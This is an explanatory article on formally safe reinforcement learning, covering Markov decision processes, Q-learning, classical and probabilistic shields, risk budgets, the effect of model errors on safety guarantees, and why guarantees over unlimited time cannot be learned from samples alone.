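# Known-Model Assumptions in Formally Safe Reinforcement Learning, and What It Costs to Drop Them

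## Markov decision processes, model-free learning and kinds of safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. After each action, the agent observes the new situation and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the technique to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The technique does not prevent the agent from doing damage, while it learns or afterwards, unless someone adds a safety requirement and a way to enforce it.

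Formal methods, which establish properties of systems by mathematical proof, could supply that enforcement. But a proof of safety covers everything the environment may do in response to the agent, so it requires knowledge that a reinforcement learner lacks at the start. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a system meets a safety requirement, needs a complete description of the environment, while a learning agent faces an unknown one and will take some dangerous actions while exploring it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for shields, components that restrict an agent's actions to those that keep a safety requirement satisfiable.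 Most shield designs assume that the safety-relevant dynamics are known, but engineers seldom know them.

### Markov decision processes

Both fields describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a drone that has to deliver a package across a grid, where some cells contain buildings and wind can push the drone off course. The definitions here use the same example, with some invented numbers.

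- A state s is the situation at one time step: the drone is in cell 4A.
- An action a is a choice open to the agent: fly north, east, south or west.
- The transition model P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s: flying north from 4A leads to 4B with probability 0.95 and, if the wind catches the drone, to 5B with probability 0.05. Cell 5B is a building.
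- A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random: in 4A, always fly west.
- The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for an action: 1 for delivering the package, −0.01 for every other move.
- The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards: with γ = 0.9, a delivery ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a delivery now.
- The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state s onwards: a cell next to the target has a high value, a cell behind a row of buildings a lower one.

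The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Some problems run in episodes of fixed length, after which the agent starts again; others continue indefinitely.

Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. These numbers satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

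Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next actions a′. Anyone who knows P and r can solve the equation by value iteration, without flying the drone. The method starts with any table of guesses, puts it into the right-hand side to get a new table, and repeats. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show that each round multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 44 rounds are enough to cut it to a hundredth of its initial size.

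Q-learning does without P. The agent acts, sees one next state s′ and one reward r, and moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the estimate for "north from 4A" is 0.5, the move costs 0.01, the best estimate in the next cell is 0.8, and α is 0.1. The bracket is then −0.01 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.21, and the estimate rises to 0.521. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call Q-learning a stochastic approximation of value iteration. Over many visits, the next states occur in the proportions given by P, so the running average replaces value iteration's sum over next states. This is awkward for safety, because the 5% chance of hitting the building affects the estimate only through the flights that hit it.

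### Model-free algorithms and unknown models

An agent that isn't given a model can either learn a controller without learning a model, or learn a model and derive a controller from it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) compares these two approaches. Q-learning takes the first, so it is model-free. A model-based algorithm counts how often each action led from one state to another, estimates P from the counts, and then plans as if the estimate were true.

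Researchers who prove theorems about these algorithms distinguish model-free from model-based algorithms by how much memory they use. Chen and colleagues follow the convention that an algorithm is model-free if it needs substantially less storage than the full model would, however much data it has seen. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a Q-table has 4,000 entries and a transition model has 4 million. Using less memory can require more data. Model-based algorithms reach the best possible sample efficiency in all the standard settings, while common versions of Q-learning fall short in some of them.

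"Model-free" describes an algorithm, while "unknown model" means that the algorithm, or the person proving something about it, does not have the model. Model-free and model-based algorithms are each used both with known and with unknown models, though people confuse the two distinctions. In the drone experiments of Koenighofer and colleagues, the agent learns with Proximal Policy Optimization, a model-free algorithm, while a shield computed from a complete model blocks its dangerous moves. The safety guarantee therefore depends entirely on a model that the learning algorithm does not use. Brorholt and colleagues start without transition probabilities. Their agent learns its policy by Q-learning and uses the same experience to estimate a model for the shield, so they class the whole algorithm as model-based. A safety guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning may therefore still depend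 on a model in the safety component, so it is worth checking for one.

An agent can be good at collecting reward without having learned its environment well enough to be safe in it. According to a result in Chen and colleagues, a total number of samples on the order of S / ((1 − γ)³ε²), up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the value of a fixed policy to within ε in every state, where S is the number of states. The transition table for that policy has about S² entries, so with γ and ε fixed, an agent can have good value estimates long before it has an accurate model. Expected reward is an average, so overlooking a transition of probability one in a thousand hardly changes it, but a claim that the drone never crashes is false if that transition ends in a building.

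### Degrees of knowledge

A model can be unknown to different degrees, depending both on what the designer knows before the first step and, separately, on how the agent is allowed to gather data.

The strongest assumption about prior knowledge is that the full transition model is known, including every probability. A weaker assumption is that only the transition graph is known. The graph records, for example, that moving north from 4A can lead only to 4B or 5B, but not how likely each outcome is. Brorholt and colleagues consider this much more realistic than knowing exact probabilities. That seems right for a board game or a warehouse grid, but for a machine operating outdoors even the graph is a strong assumption, because any transition missing from it is assumed to be impossible.

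An even weaker assumption is that the designer does not know which transitions exist, but does know a minimum probability, p_min, that each of them must have. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples alone cannot rule a transition out. Suppose the drone flies north from some cell 1,000 times and never drifts. If drift has probability 0.001, this happens about 37% of the time. But if the designer knows that p_min is 0.01, the chance of missing a possible drift 1,000 times in a row is below one in 20,000. More generally, once the lower confidence bounds on the probabilities of the successors already seen add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min is left, so the designer can rule out any other successor.

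Settings also differ in how the agent gathers data. With simulator access (also called a generative model), the agent can choose any state and action and sample a next state as often as it likes, without seeing the transition probabilities P. It can place a simulated drone beside a building in a gale 20,000 times without endangering anyone. A guarantee proved from these samples holds for the real drone only if the simulator samples from the real P.

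Many agents can only run from a fixed start state, with a reset after each episode, so to learn about a distant cell they must fly through whatever lies on the way. An agent with one run and no resets is worse off, because a mistake that leads to a state with no way out ends its learning. Other learners cannot act at all and work from a fixed log of someone else's decisions, which may not include the action in question.

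Published methods take one item from each group. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a simulator and either the graph or p_min. Brorholt and colleagues assume the graph and runs from the initial state, so accidents during data collection are a concern for them. In both cases, the prior knowledge needs to cover just a safety abstraction, which is a reduced model that keeps only the dynamics relevant to the safety requirement. For the drone, the abstraction can leave out the temperature and the delivery address.

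### "Always avoid" and "eventually reach"

A guarantee also needs an exact statement of what the agent must do. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements over time. Its formulas combine simple facts about a state, such as "the drone is inside a building", with operators that say when those facts must hold. Two operators do most of the work here. G, read "globally", means at every step from now on, and F, read "eventually", means at some step, now or later. Goodall and colleagues use a small Pac-Man game in which the player should collect food and keep away from a ghost:

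G(not ghost) and F(food)

The first half is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. If the player violates it, the finite sequence of moves up to the meeting with the ghost is enough to show the violation. "Eventually food" is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens at some point. No finite stretch of play can show a violation, because a player who has eaten nothing in a million steps may still eat at the next. Since an agent's experience is always finite, it can include a violation of "always avoid" but can never establish a violation of "eventually reach". Adding a deadline turns "eventually reach" into a safety property. For example, any violation of "reach the target within 30 minutes" is evident after 31 minutes.

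### Kinds of guarantee

The strictest guarantee is that no violation ever happens, whatever the environment does. For a safety property in a finite MDP, this is equivalent to a violation probability of zero, because any violation is a finite sequence of possible steps, and every such sequence has positive probability. Whether the guarantee can hold therefore depends only on the transition graph, not on the sizes of the transition probabilities.

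Guaranteeing that a violation never happens is often impossible or sacrifices too much reward. A weaker guarantee allows a violation with probability at most some threshold, and checking it requires the transition probabilities or bounds on them. The guarantee must also specify a period, because small risks accumulate. At 0.1% per step, the chance of an accident is about 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000, and over unlimited time an accident is certain. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore often fix a horizon, such as the mission length or battery life. In one of their demonstrations, with a horizon of 20 steps, a shield with a threshold of 3% or 5% lets a drone fly between two buildings. With a threshold of zero, the drone has to fly around them and collects less reward.

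If the probabilities are estimated from data, the guarantee holds only with some confidence, for example 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1%. Theorists call this a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, meaning that the result is within a tolerance ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The 1% is the risk of a violation in flight when the bound is correct. The remaining 5% is the risk that the sample was unrepresentative, in which case the bound may be wrong by any amount. Together, they put the overall chance of a violation at no more than about 6%.

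In a constrained MDP, the agent usually has to maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. Goodall and colleagues regard this as a softer kind of safety because it controls the average cost and not the cost of each run. Discounting softens it further. If a crash costs 1 and the discount factor for costs is 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step stays within a budget of 0.01. This weakness comes from how the cost is defined. If only the first violation has a cost, set to 1 and not discounted, the expected cost is exactly the violation probability.

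The weakest guarantee is one in the limit, where the policy becomes optimal as experience grows without bound. Most early theory about Q-learning was of this type. Such a guarantee doesn't bound how long the policy takes to become good or limit what goes wrong before then.

According to Goodall and colleagues, exact safety dynamics support hard or probabilistic guarantees, a cautious abstraction supports worst-case guarantees, and learned models support guarantees that are "high-confidence or empirically calibrated". Those last two kinds differ greatly, since a high-confidence guarantee is a theorem with an error probability attached, while an empirically calibrated one means that the system did well in tests.

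### Safety during training and safety of the final policy

Any of these guarantees can apply to the trained policy, to the agent's behaviour throughout training, or to both. The difference matters in the first drone demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues, where a second drone tries to collide with the agent's. The unshielded agent eventually learns to avoid it and earns about as much reward as the shielded agent, so testing only the finished policies would reveal little difference. But the unshielded agent collides many times during training, while the shielded agent never does.

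The reason is exploration. Under a common rule, which Brorholt and colleagues also use, the agent takes a random action with some fixed probability and otherwise follows its current best policy. Unless something filters the random actions, some of them will be dangerous. Collecting data first and computing a shield afterwards doesn't help, because the data collection is then unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their agent is safe, with the stated confidence, both while it learns its policy and when it is deployed, but they first sample every action in every state. This sampling is harmless in a simulator, but with a real drone it would include flying towards the buildings.

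Some recent work aims for the stronger guarantee, safety throughout learning, without a known model. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep a finite set of candidate dynamics and require the agent to satisfy its constraints under all of them. They prove that the guarantee holds with high probability, and they have run the method on robot hardware. The proof needs regularity conditions, which the designers have to assume before collecting any data.

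## How a known model yields a safety guarantee

Such conditions replace a stronger assumption behind the first shields, that the designer has a model of how the environment can respond to each action. With this model, the designer can work out before learning begins which actions could make an accident unavoidable, and block them.

### Classical shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve. When open, the valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Within these rules, the agent should save heating energy, but it has to learn how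 energy use depends on the water level.

The construction starts from the requirement, written in LTL. With X for "at the next step", the rule about closing the valve reads:

G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))

Under this formula, whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A standard algorithm translates such formulas into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action per step and moves to an error state as soon as the sequence breaks the requirement. For the valve rule, the automaton only has to store the current setting and how many seconds the valve has kept it.

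The designer also supplies a safety abstraction. In the tank's abstraction, the level falls by 0 to 1 litre per second when the valve is closed and rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when it is open. An abstraction is valid if it permits every sequence of observations that the real environment can produce. It may permit others too, so a finite abstraction can represent an environment that has infinitely many states or that the designer knows only roughly.

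Combining the automaton and the abstraction gives a game, which has 602 states for the tank. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state. Koenighofer and colleagues describe an algorithm that works backwards to find the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. It starts with the set of losing states and repeatedly adds every state in which, whatever action the agent picks, the environment has a permitted observation that leads into the set. When there is nothing left to add, the remaining states form the winning region. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the game.

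The shield allows an action only if every permitted response keeps the game inside the winning region. It therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, one second of inflow would be safe, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres could flow in and none out, and the level would reach 100. The shield also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres.

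The safety proof is by induction. The game starts in the winning region, and every state in that region has at least one action that keeps the game there however the environment responds, so the shield always has such an action to allow. Because the region contains no losing state, the agent never violates the requirement, regardless of what it has learned so far.

"Whatever the response" means any response that the abstraction permits, and the proof depends on this. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won once the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. If a pipe burst and the tank lost 5 litres in a second, the game would move to a state in which the agent can no longer lose, and the shield would permit every action from then on. A designer can add an alarm because the mismatch is visible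 when it happens, but the theorem no longer applies after that point.

This construction doesn't use probabilities, because an absolute guarantee depends only on the transition graph. It doesn't use the reward either, so the same shield would work for an agent with a different goal. Within these limits, the shield is also as permissive as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action it blocks, in some MDP consistent with the abstraction, taking that action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards.

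### Preemptive and post-posed shields

At each step, a preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. For the agent, this is the same as learning in an MDP with the unsafe actions removed. The shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept such a list, which some cannot.

A post-posed shield sits between the agent and the environment, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones. It works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy designed without a shield in mind. Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways for the agent to learn when the shield replaces its action. The agent can record a punishment for the action it chose, or it can credit that action with the reward that the replacement earned. Under the second rule, the agent may come to prefer an unsafe action because the shield always replaces it with a good one. Even punishments do not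 guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training under either rule.

The choice affected the results. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues used Q-learning to train a robot to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. The agent ranked its preferred actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the best path. Agents that were punished or proposed only one action learned longer paths. In another experiment, a simulated car with a neural-network controller learned to drive around a block. It learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

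A learner can keep its convergence guarantee under shielding. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP converges on this one. This argument requires the shield to stay fixed during learning, because a shield that changes as its model improves also changes the MDP the agent is learning to solve.

### The least probability of a violation

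Classical shielding treats a gust of wind that comes once a century the same as one that comes every minute. If every action carries some small risk, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. A small example shows this and is also useful for comparing the methods that follow.

Suppose a robot has to get past a cliff edge, and the allowed risk of falling is 0.01. The short route runs close to the edge, and the robot falls with probability 0.02. The long route stays farther from the edge, and the robot falls with probability 0.002. If the robot doesn't fall, it reaches the goal safely. A check that uses only the transition graph, without the probabilities, rejects both routes because either can end in a fall, even though the long route is well within the allowed risk.

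Probabilistic shielding uses the numbers. Write β(s) for the least probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s, if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. In an unsafe state, β(s) = 1. In every other state it satisfies a Bellman equation:

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

The transition model P weights each next state in the sum. Besides P, the designer needs only a list of the unsafe states. Unlike the equation for Q-values, this one takes a minimum instead of a maximum and has no reward or discount factor. In the cliff example, β is 1 after a fall and 0 at the goal, so at the start it is the smaller of 0.02 and 0.002, which is 0.002. This is below the limit of 0.01, so a policy that meets the limit exists.

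Without a discount factor, value iteration no longer shrinks the error by a known factor in each round, so it is harder to tell when to stop. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches β from below. If it stops early, it understates the risk. A safety proof needs an upper bound, so the paper uses interval iteration, a variant that approaches β from above and below at once.

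### Why a limit on each action is not enough

Once β is known, the obvious shield compares the risk of each action with a threshold. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, used a relative one. They take the least violation probability v(a) that is still achievable after action a, and permit a only if

δ · v(a) ≤ v(safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At the cliff, the short way passes whenever δ is at most 0.1, although its risk is twice what is allowed, because the rule compares the two ways with each other and never with the limit of 0.01. A relative rule does have one advantage: it always leaves at least one action, even in a state where everything is dangerous.

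An absolute threshold would fix the cliff example but not the underlying problem, which is that v(a) assumes the agent acts as safely as possible after taking a. A learning agent does not do that, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that "a sequence of bad choices" may make a violation highly likely.

Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment. An agent chooses four times between a safe action A and a risky action B, which causes an accident with probability 0.1 each time. The total risk may not exceed 0.1. Taking B once is acceptable if the agent takes only A afterwards. This is true at each of the four steps, so a shield that evaluates actions one at a time always permits B. An agent that takes B every time has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Forbidding B altogether works in this case, but in general it can leave the agent with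 no permitted action. Koenighofer and colleagues knowingly choose to permit B at each step because they do not want a shield to restrict the agent for past risks that did not cause an accident.

Shields of this kind can still be very useful. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, Jansen and colleagues' agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without. In their largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead there, too few to keep the agent from being surrounded. It still raised the average score from about −129 to 340 by keeping the agent alive longer.

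### The risk budget

To guarantee the total, the shield has to keep account of the risk already taken. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this by adding a number q to the state. They call it a safety level, and it works like a budget: it is the largest violation probability that the agent may still incur from here on. At the start, q equals the allowed risk p. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also names the budget q′(s′) that it will have in each possible next state s′. The shield checks two conditions:

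1. Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q. The expected next budget does not exceed the current one.
2. q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′. No state receives a budget too small to be achievable.

If the agent chooses its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its choices.

The proof that the total risk stays within p uses induction on n to show that, from any safe state with budget q, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most q. For n = 0, the probability is zero. Suppose the bound holds for n steps. The probability of a violation within n + 1 steps is the average, weighted by P, of the probabilities of a violation within n steps from each next state. Each of these is at most that state's budget, by assumption if the state is safe, and because β and therefore the budget are 1 if it is unsafe. By the first condition, the average of the budgets is at most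 q, so the bound holds for every n and hence without any time limit. The second condition ensures that the agent always has a permitted choice. The argument covers every policy that respects the shield, including the erratic ones at the start of training.

At the cliff, the budget at the start is 0.01. A fall requires a budget of 1 and the goal requires none. If the robot takes the short way with probability x, the first condition becomes

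0.02x + 0.002(1 − x) ≤ 0.01

so x can be at most 4/9. The best safe policy takes the short way in four runs out of nine. If the short way earns 10 on average and the long way 5, this policy earns about 7.2, where a threshold of 0.01 on each action would allow only 5. Whether anyone wants such a policy is another matter. The 1% is an average over the robot's own coin toss, and in four runs out of nine, the robot knowingly takes a 2% risk. A regulator who wants every single run to meet the limit would have to forbid mixing, and accept the lower reward.

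Suppose the robot has to pass the edge twice and takes the long way first. The first condition then allows a remaining budget of (0.01 − 0.002) / 0.998, or about 0.0080. At the second crossing, the robot may take the short way with probability at most about one third, whereas a shield with no memory would allow 4/9 again. Five crossings by the long way carry a total risk of 0.00996, which uses up nearly the whole budget. For six crossings, even the safest policy has a risk of 0.0119, so no shield can meet the limit.

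Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, with the exact β, the best policy under their shield gets as much reward as the best policy of any kind that meets the safety limit. With a close upper bound on β, it gets nearly as much, as long as some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires. Linear programming gives comparable guarantees but scales poorly to large problems. In their experiments, the shielded agent stayed within its safety limit throughout training and testing. One task was a Pac-Man game with over 100,000 states in its safety abstraction and a limit of 0.01. In another, the agent had to get past lava on a grid where 4% of its moves went astray. It learned more slowly there than an unshielded agent, which walked straight ahead on a route too risky to meet the limit.

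The stronger guarantee depends more heavily on the model because it requires P to compute β and again every time the shield checks the first condition.

### What a wrong model does

Suppose the true probability of slipping on the long way is 0.003, but the model uses 0.002. For one crossing the error is harmless, because 0.003 is still well below the limit of 0.01. For five crossings, the shield computes a risk of 0.00996 and allows them, but the true risk is 0.0149. The robot exceeds the limit by about half, even though every step of the proof is valid for the model the designer supplied.

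In general, let η be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. In the example, η is 0.001. Imagine running the model and the real environment side by side with the same policy. One can couple their random outcomes so that, as long as the two are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. After T steps, they have never parted with probability at least (1 − η)^T. Any event within those T steps therefore has nearly the same probability in both, with a difference of at most

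1 − (1 − η)^T ≤ T · η

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound given by the expression on the left for a general notion of approximately equal systems. They also show that the bound is tight, because for any η and T there are systems that differ by exactly this much. A better bound therefore requires knowing more about the environment.

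With a per-step error of 0.001, the bound T · η reaches 1 over 1,000 steps, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The exact expression gives 0.63, so a model may put the risk of a 1,000-step mission at zero when the true risk is 63%. To know the risk to within 0.01 over the same mission, the designer needs a model with a per-step error of at most 0.00001. The proofs in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) likewise require a per-step error of at most ε/n to keep the error over n steps within ε. *RECREG* (2026), a shielding method that relies on recovery from dangerous situations, has the same requirement.

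This bound describes the worst case, in which every error makes the real environment more dangerous than the model and the agent encounters the errors at every step. The cliff example comes close to the bound, which is 0.00996 + 5 · 0.001 = 0.01496. Real errors may partly cancel, or lie in places where a slip does no harm. For problems without a time limit, T is infinite and the bound gives no information. A useful bound is still possible if the outcome is settled quickly. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives one that depends on how many steps pass before the system reaches its target or fails.

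Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations and limited the shield to ten steps, partly because model error accumulates. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues showed the effect of this error directly by building the 2025 risk-budget shield from estimated probabilities and treating them as exact. With small and moderate samples, the agent often failed to meet the safety requirement while still collecting plenty of reward, so its score did not reveal the problem. Their remedy, the robust shield, guards against a set of possible probabilities.

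Classical shields don't use probabilities, so errors in probability estimates don't affect them. However, omitting a possible transition from the abstraction voids the guarantee, even if that transition is extremely rare. A designer who is unsure whether a transition is possible can include it, and the shield remains correct but blocks more actions. When a model requires exact probabilities, the designer can err on the side of safety only by knowing which outcomes are harmful.

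### Reasons for assuming a model

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the set of safe actions depends on the state of the environment, the shield requires information about which actions are safe in each state, and experience cannot provide this before the first accident. This is a convincing argument for some prior knowledge, but it does not establish that the knowledge must be a transition model. In their 2025 paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mention an alternative, a known policy that stays safe even when it occasionally takes a random action. An agent could follow this policy to gather the data for β without any violations.

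Assuming a known model is often reasonable for engineered systems. The capacity of a tank and the maximum flow through a valve are on the data sheet, and the layout of a warehouse is on its floor plan. When engineers can write a machine's physics as equations, they can use a theorem prover in place of a game solver. Data sheets, floor plans and equations mostly supply limits on what can happen, which suits classical shields. A probabilistic shield also needs probabilities, such as how often a robot slips, which someone usually has to measure.

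A safety abstraction can also be far smaller than the full model. In Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man game, the full MDP for one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, with a separate state for each combination of eaten and remaining dots. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and removing them leaves about 10¹² states. Looking only ten steps ahead and treating each ghost separately reduced this to many problems of around a million states each. For the largest maze, the computation took nearly six hours on a single processor core. The ghosts' behaviour model uses relative positions, such as near or far and north or south, so Jansen and colleagues could learn it in small mazes and reuse it in large ones.

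Many researchers never reach these arguments because writing a formal model is hard work. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, name two obstacles. Shield-building software did not fit into the Python programs that most researchers use for reinforcement learning, and few of those researchers know the special languages for describing MDPs. Their library TempestPy addresses the first obstacle. For the second, they built MiniGridSafe, a collection of simulated grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. One function call translates a grid world's definition into a complete formal model, with all its probabilities. The user does not have to write or even read the model, and it matches the simulator by construction.

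One test of TempestPy uses a slippery cliff above lava, where the agent slips north or south with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents soon earned a high reward and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell in throughout training. TempestPy applies its threshold to each action separately, so it does not cap the total risk as a risk budget does. In a second world, an opponent patrols the grid, and the software models it as always making the worst possible move. With a threshold of zero, there are no small risks to add up, and the shielded agent learned to avoid the opponent persistently.

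The automatic translation works only for these grid worlds so far. The software also has to list every state, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace the list with a more compact representation and to add translators for other simulators, including the robotics simulator Isaac Lab.

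## Why a guarantee over unlimited time cannot be learned from samples alone

Without a floor plan, a data sheet or a simulator's source code to supply the model, an agent has to learn about its environment from samples. A designer can work out in advance how many samples are enough for the requirement "do not crash in the next 1,000 steps", but no number set in advance is enough for "never crash".

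Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They consider a learner that receives an LTL formula, a tolerance ε, an allowed failure probability δ, and the numbers of states and actions, and fixes a number of samples N from these alone. After drawing N samples, it must output a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable, and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ in every MDP of the given size. Such a learner exists if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed H such that the first H steps of every run determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

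"Stay inside the fence for 100 steps" is finitary, with H = 100. "Never leave the fence" and "eventually reach the charger" are not, because neither has a time limit.

### Two mirror-image environments

The proof uses two MDPs, illustrated here by a robot facing two sticking doors. The robot starts in state g. One door leads to its charging station, h, and the other to a stairwell, q, and the robot can never leave h or q. Each push opens the door with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. In the first MDP, action a₁ pushes the door to h and action a₂ pushes the door to q. In the second, a₁ pushes the door to q and a₂ pushes the door to h.

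Suppose the requirement is "eventually reach h". Given unlimited time, a robot that always pushes the correct door succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, while one that always pushes the other door ends up in the stairwell with probability 1. A policy can also mix the two actions, but its success probabilities in the two MDPs still add up to 1, because the push that finally opens a door is correct in one MDP and wrong in the other. So if ε is below one half, no policy is good enough in both MDPs, and the learner has to find out which one it is in.

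A push that leaves the door shut is equally likely in both MDPs, so it carries no information about which is which. Only an opening door does. The chance that N samples include one is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the chance that 100,000 samples include the transition is about 9.5%. Otherwise the learner has to guess, and no guessing rule can do better than even in both MDPs. So in at least one of them, the learner's overall chance of finding a good policy is at most about 55%.

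In general, the learner fails in one of the two MDPs with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05 and p at one in a million, that is about 2.3 million samples. A designer who knew p could collect them, but the learner is not given p. If the designer settles on 2.3 million, that is too few for an environment where p is one in a billion. The required number grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed N is enough for every p.

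The same lower bound on N applies if the requirement is instead "never reach q". In these MDPs some door opens sooner or later with probability 1, so a robot that never reaches q reaches h, and the two requirements have the same probability of success under every policy. A single fall down the stairs would reveal the danger, but however many samples are fixed beforehand, the learner may not see one.

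Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every formula that is not finitary. For each one, they find either an infinite run that satisfies the formula but could, at infinitely many points, be continued differently to violate it, or an infinite run that violates the formula but could, at infinitely many points, be continued differently to satisfy it. They then build a pair of MDPs in which one exit continues this run and the other leads to the continuation that reverses the outcome, so the learner must tell the exits apart, as in the two-door problem.

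### Why simulator access does not help

The impossibility proof holds even if the learner has a simulator. The learner can then place the robot in front of the doors for all N samples, which is the best way to use them, and the bound of 1 − (1 − p)^N is calculated for that case. A simulator saves the robot from injury and from walking back to the doors, but it doesn't make a rare transition more frequent. An agent that must start from a fixed state and reset after each run can do no better, because a learner with a simulator could imitate it. A simulator removes the difficulty only if the designer can read the probabilities from its code, as TempestPy's translation does for grid worlds, and in that case the model is known.

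Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms for LTL requirements on the two-door problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from about 0 to about 1 as the number of samples grew. The rise came after more samples when p was smaller, so a user who does not know p cannot tell how likely the algorithm is to have learned a near-optimal policy.

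In the same experiment, the algorithms need few samples when p is 0.1. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst case over all environments. It shows that no sample size chosen without knowledge of the environment guarantees a good policy in every environment. A particular environment may still be easy to learn, and a policy learned from finitely many samples may still be good. The theorem also does not rule out algorithms that become optimal only in the limit. Yet the difficult case is realistic in safety problems, because a long uneventful record followed by a rare and permanent failure is a fair description of many accidents in well-run systems.

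### How a tiny error changes the best policy

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently reached a related result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They attribute the difficulty to the fact that a small change in the transition probabilities can change which policy is best for "never crash."

The following example, with invented numbers, has the same structure as theirs. A machine can idle without any risk, or it can move once to another location, with a 99% risk of crashing on the way and none afterwards. Idling forever is best. But if idling carried a risk of one in a billion per step, then over unlimited time it would end in a crash with certainty, and the best policy would be to move at once, with a 1% chance of avoiding a crash. So if the true risk of idling is zero and a learner estimates it at one in a billion, the learner will choose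 a policy that crashes 99% of the time, although a perfectly safe one exists. By contrast, a small enough change in the probabilities changes the expected total of discounted rewards only slightly, which is why learning algorithms can give PAC guarantees for discounted rewards.

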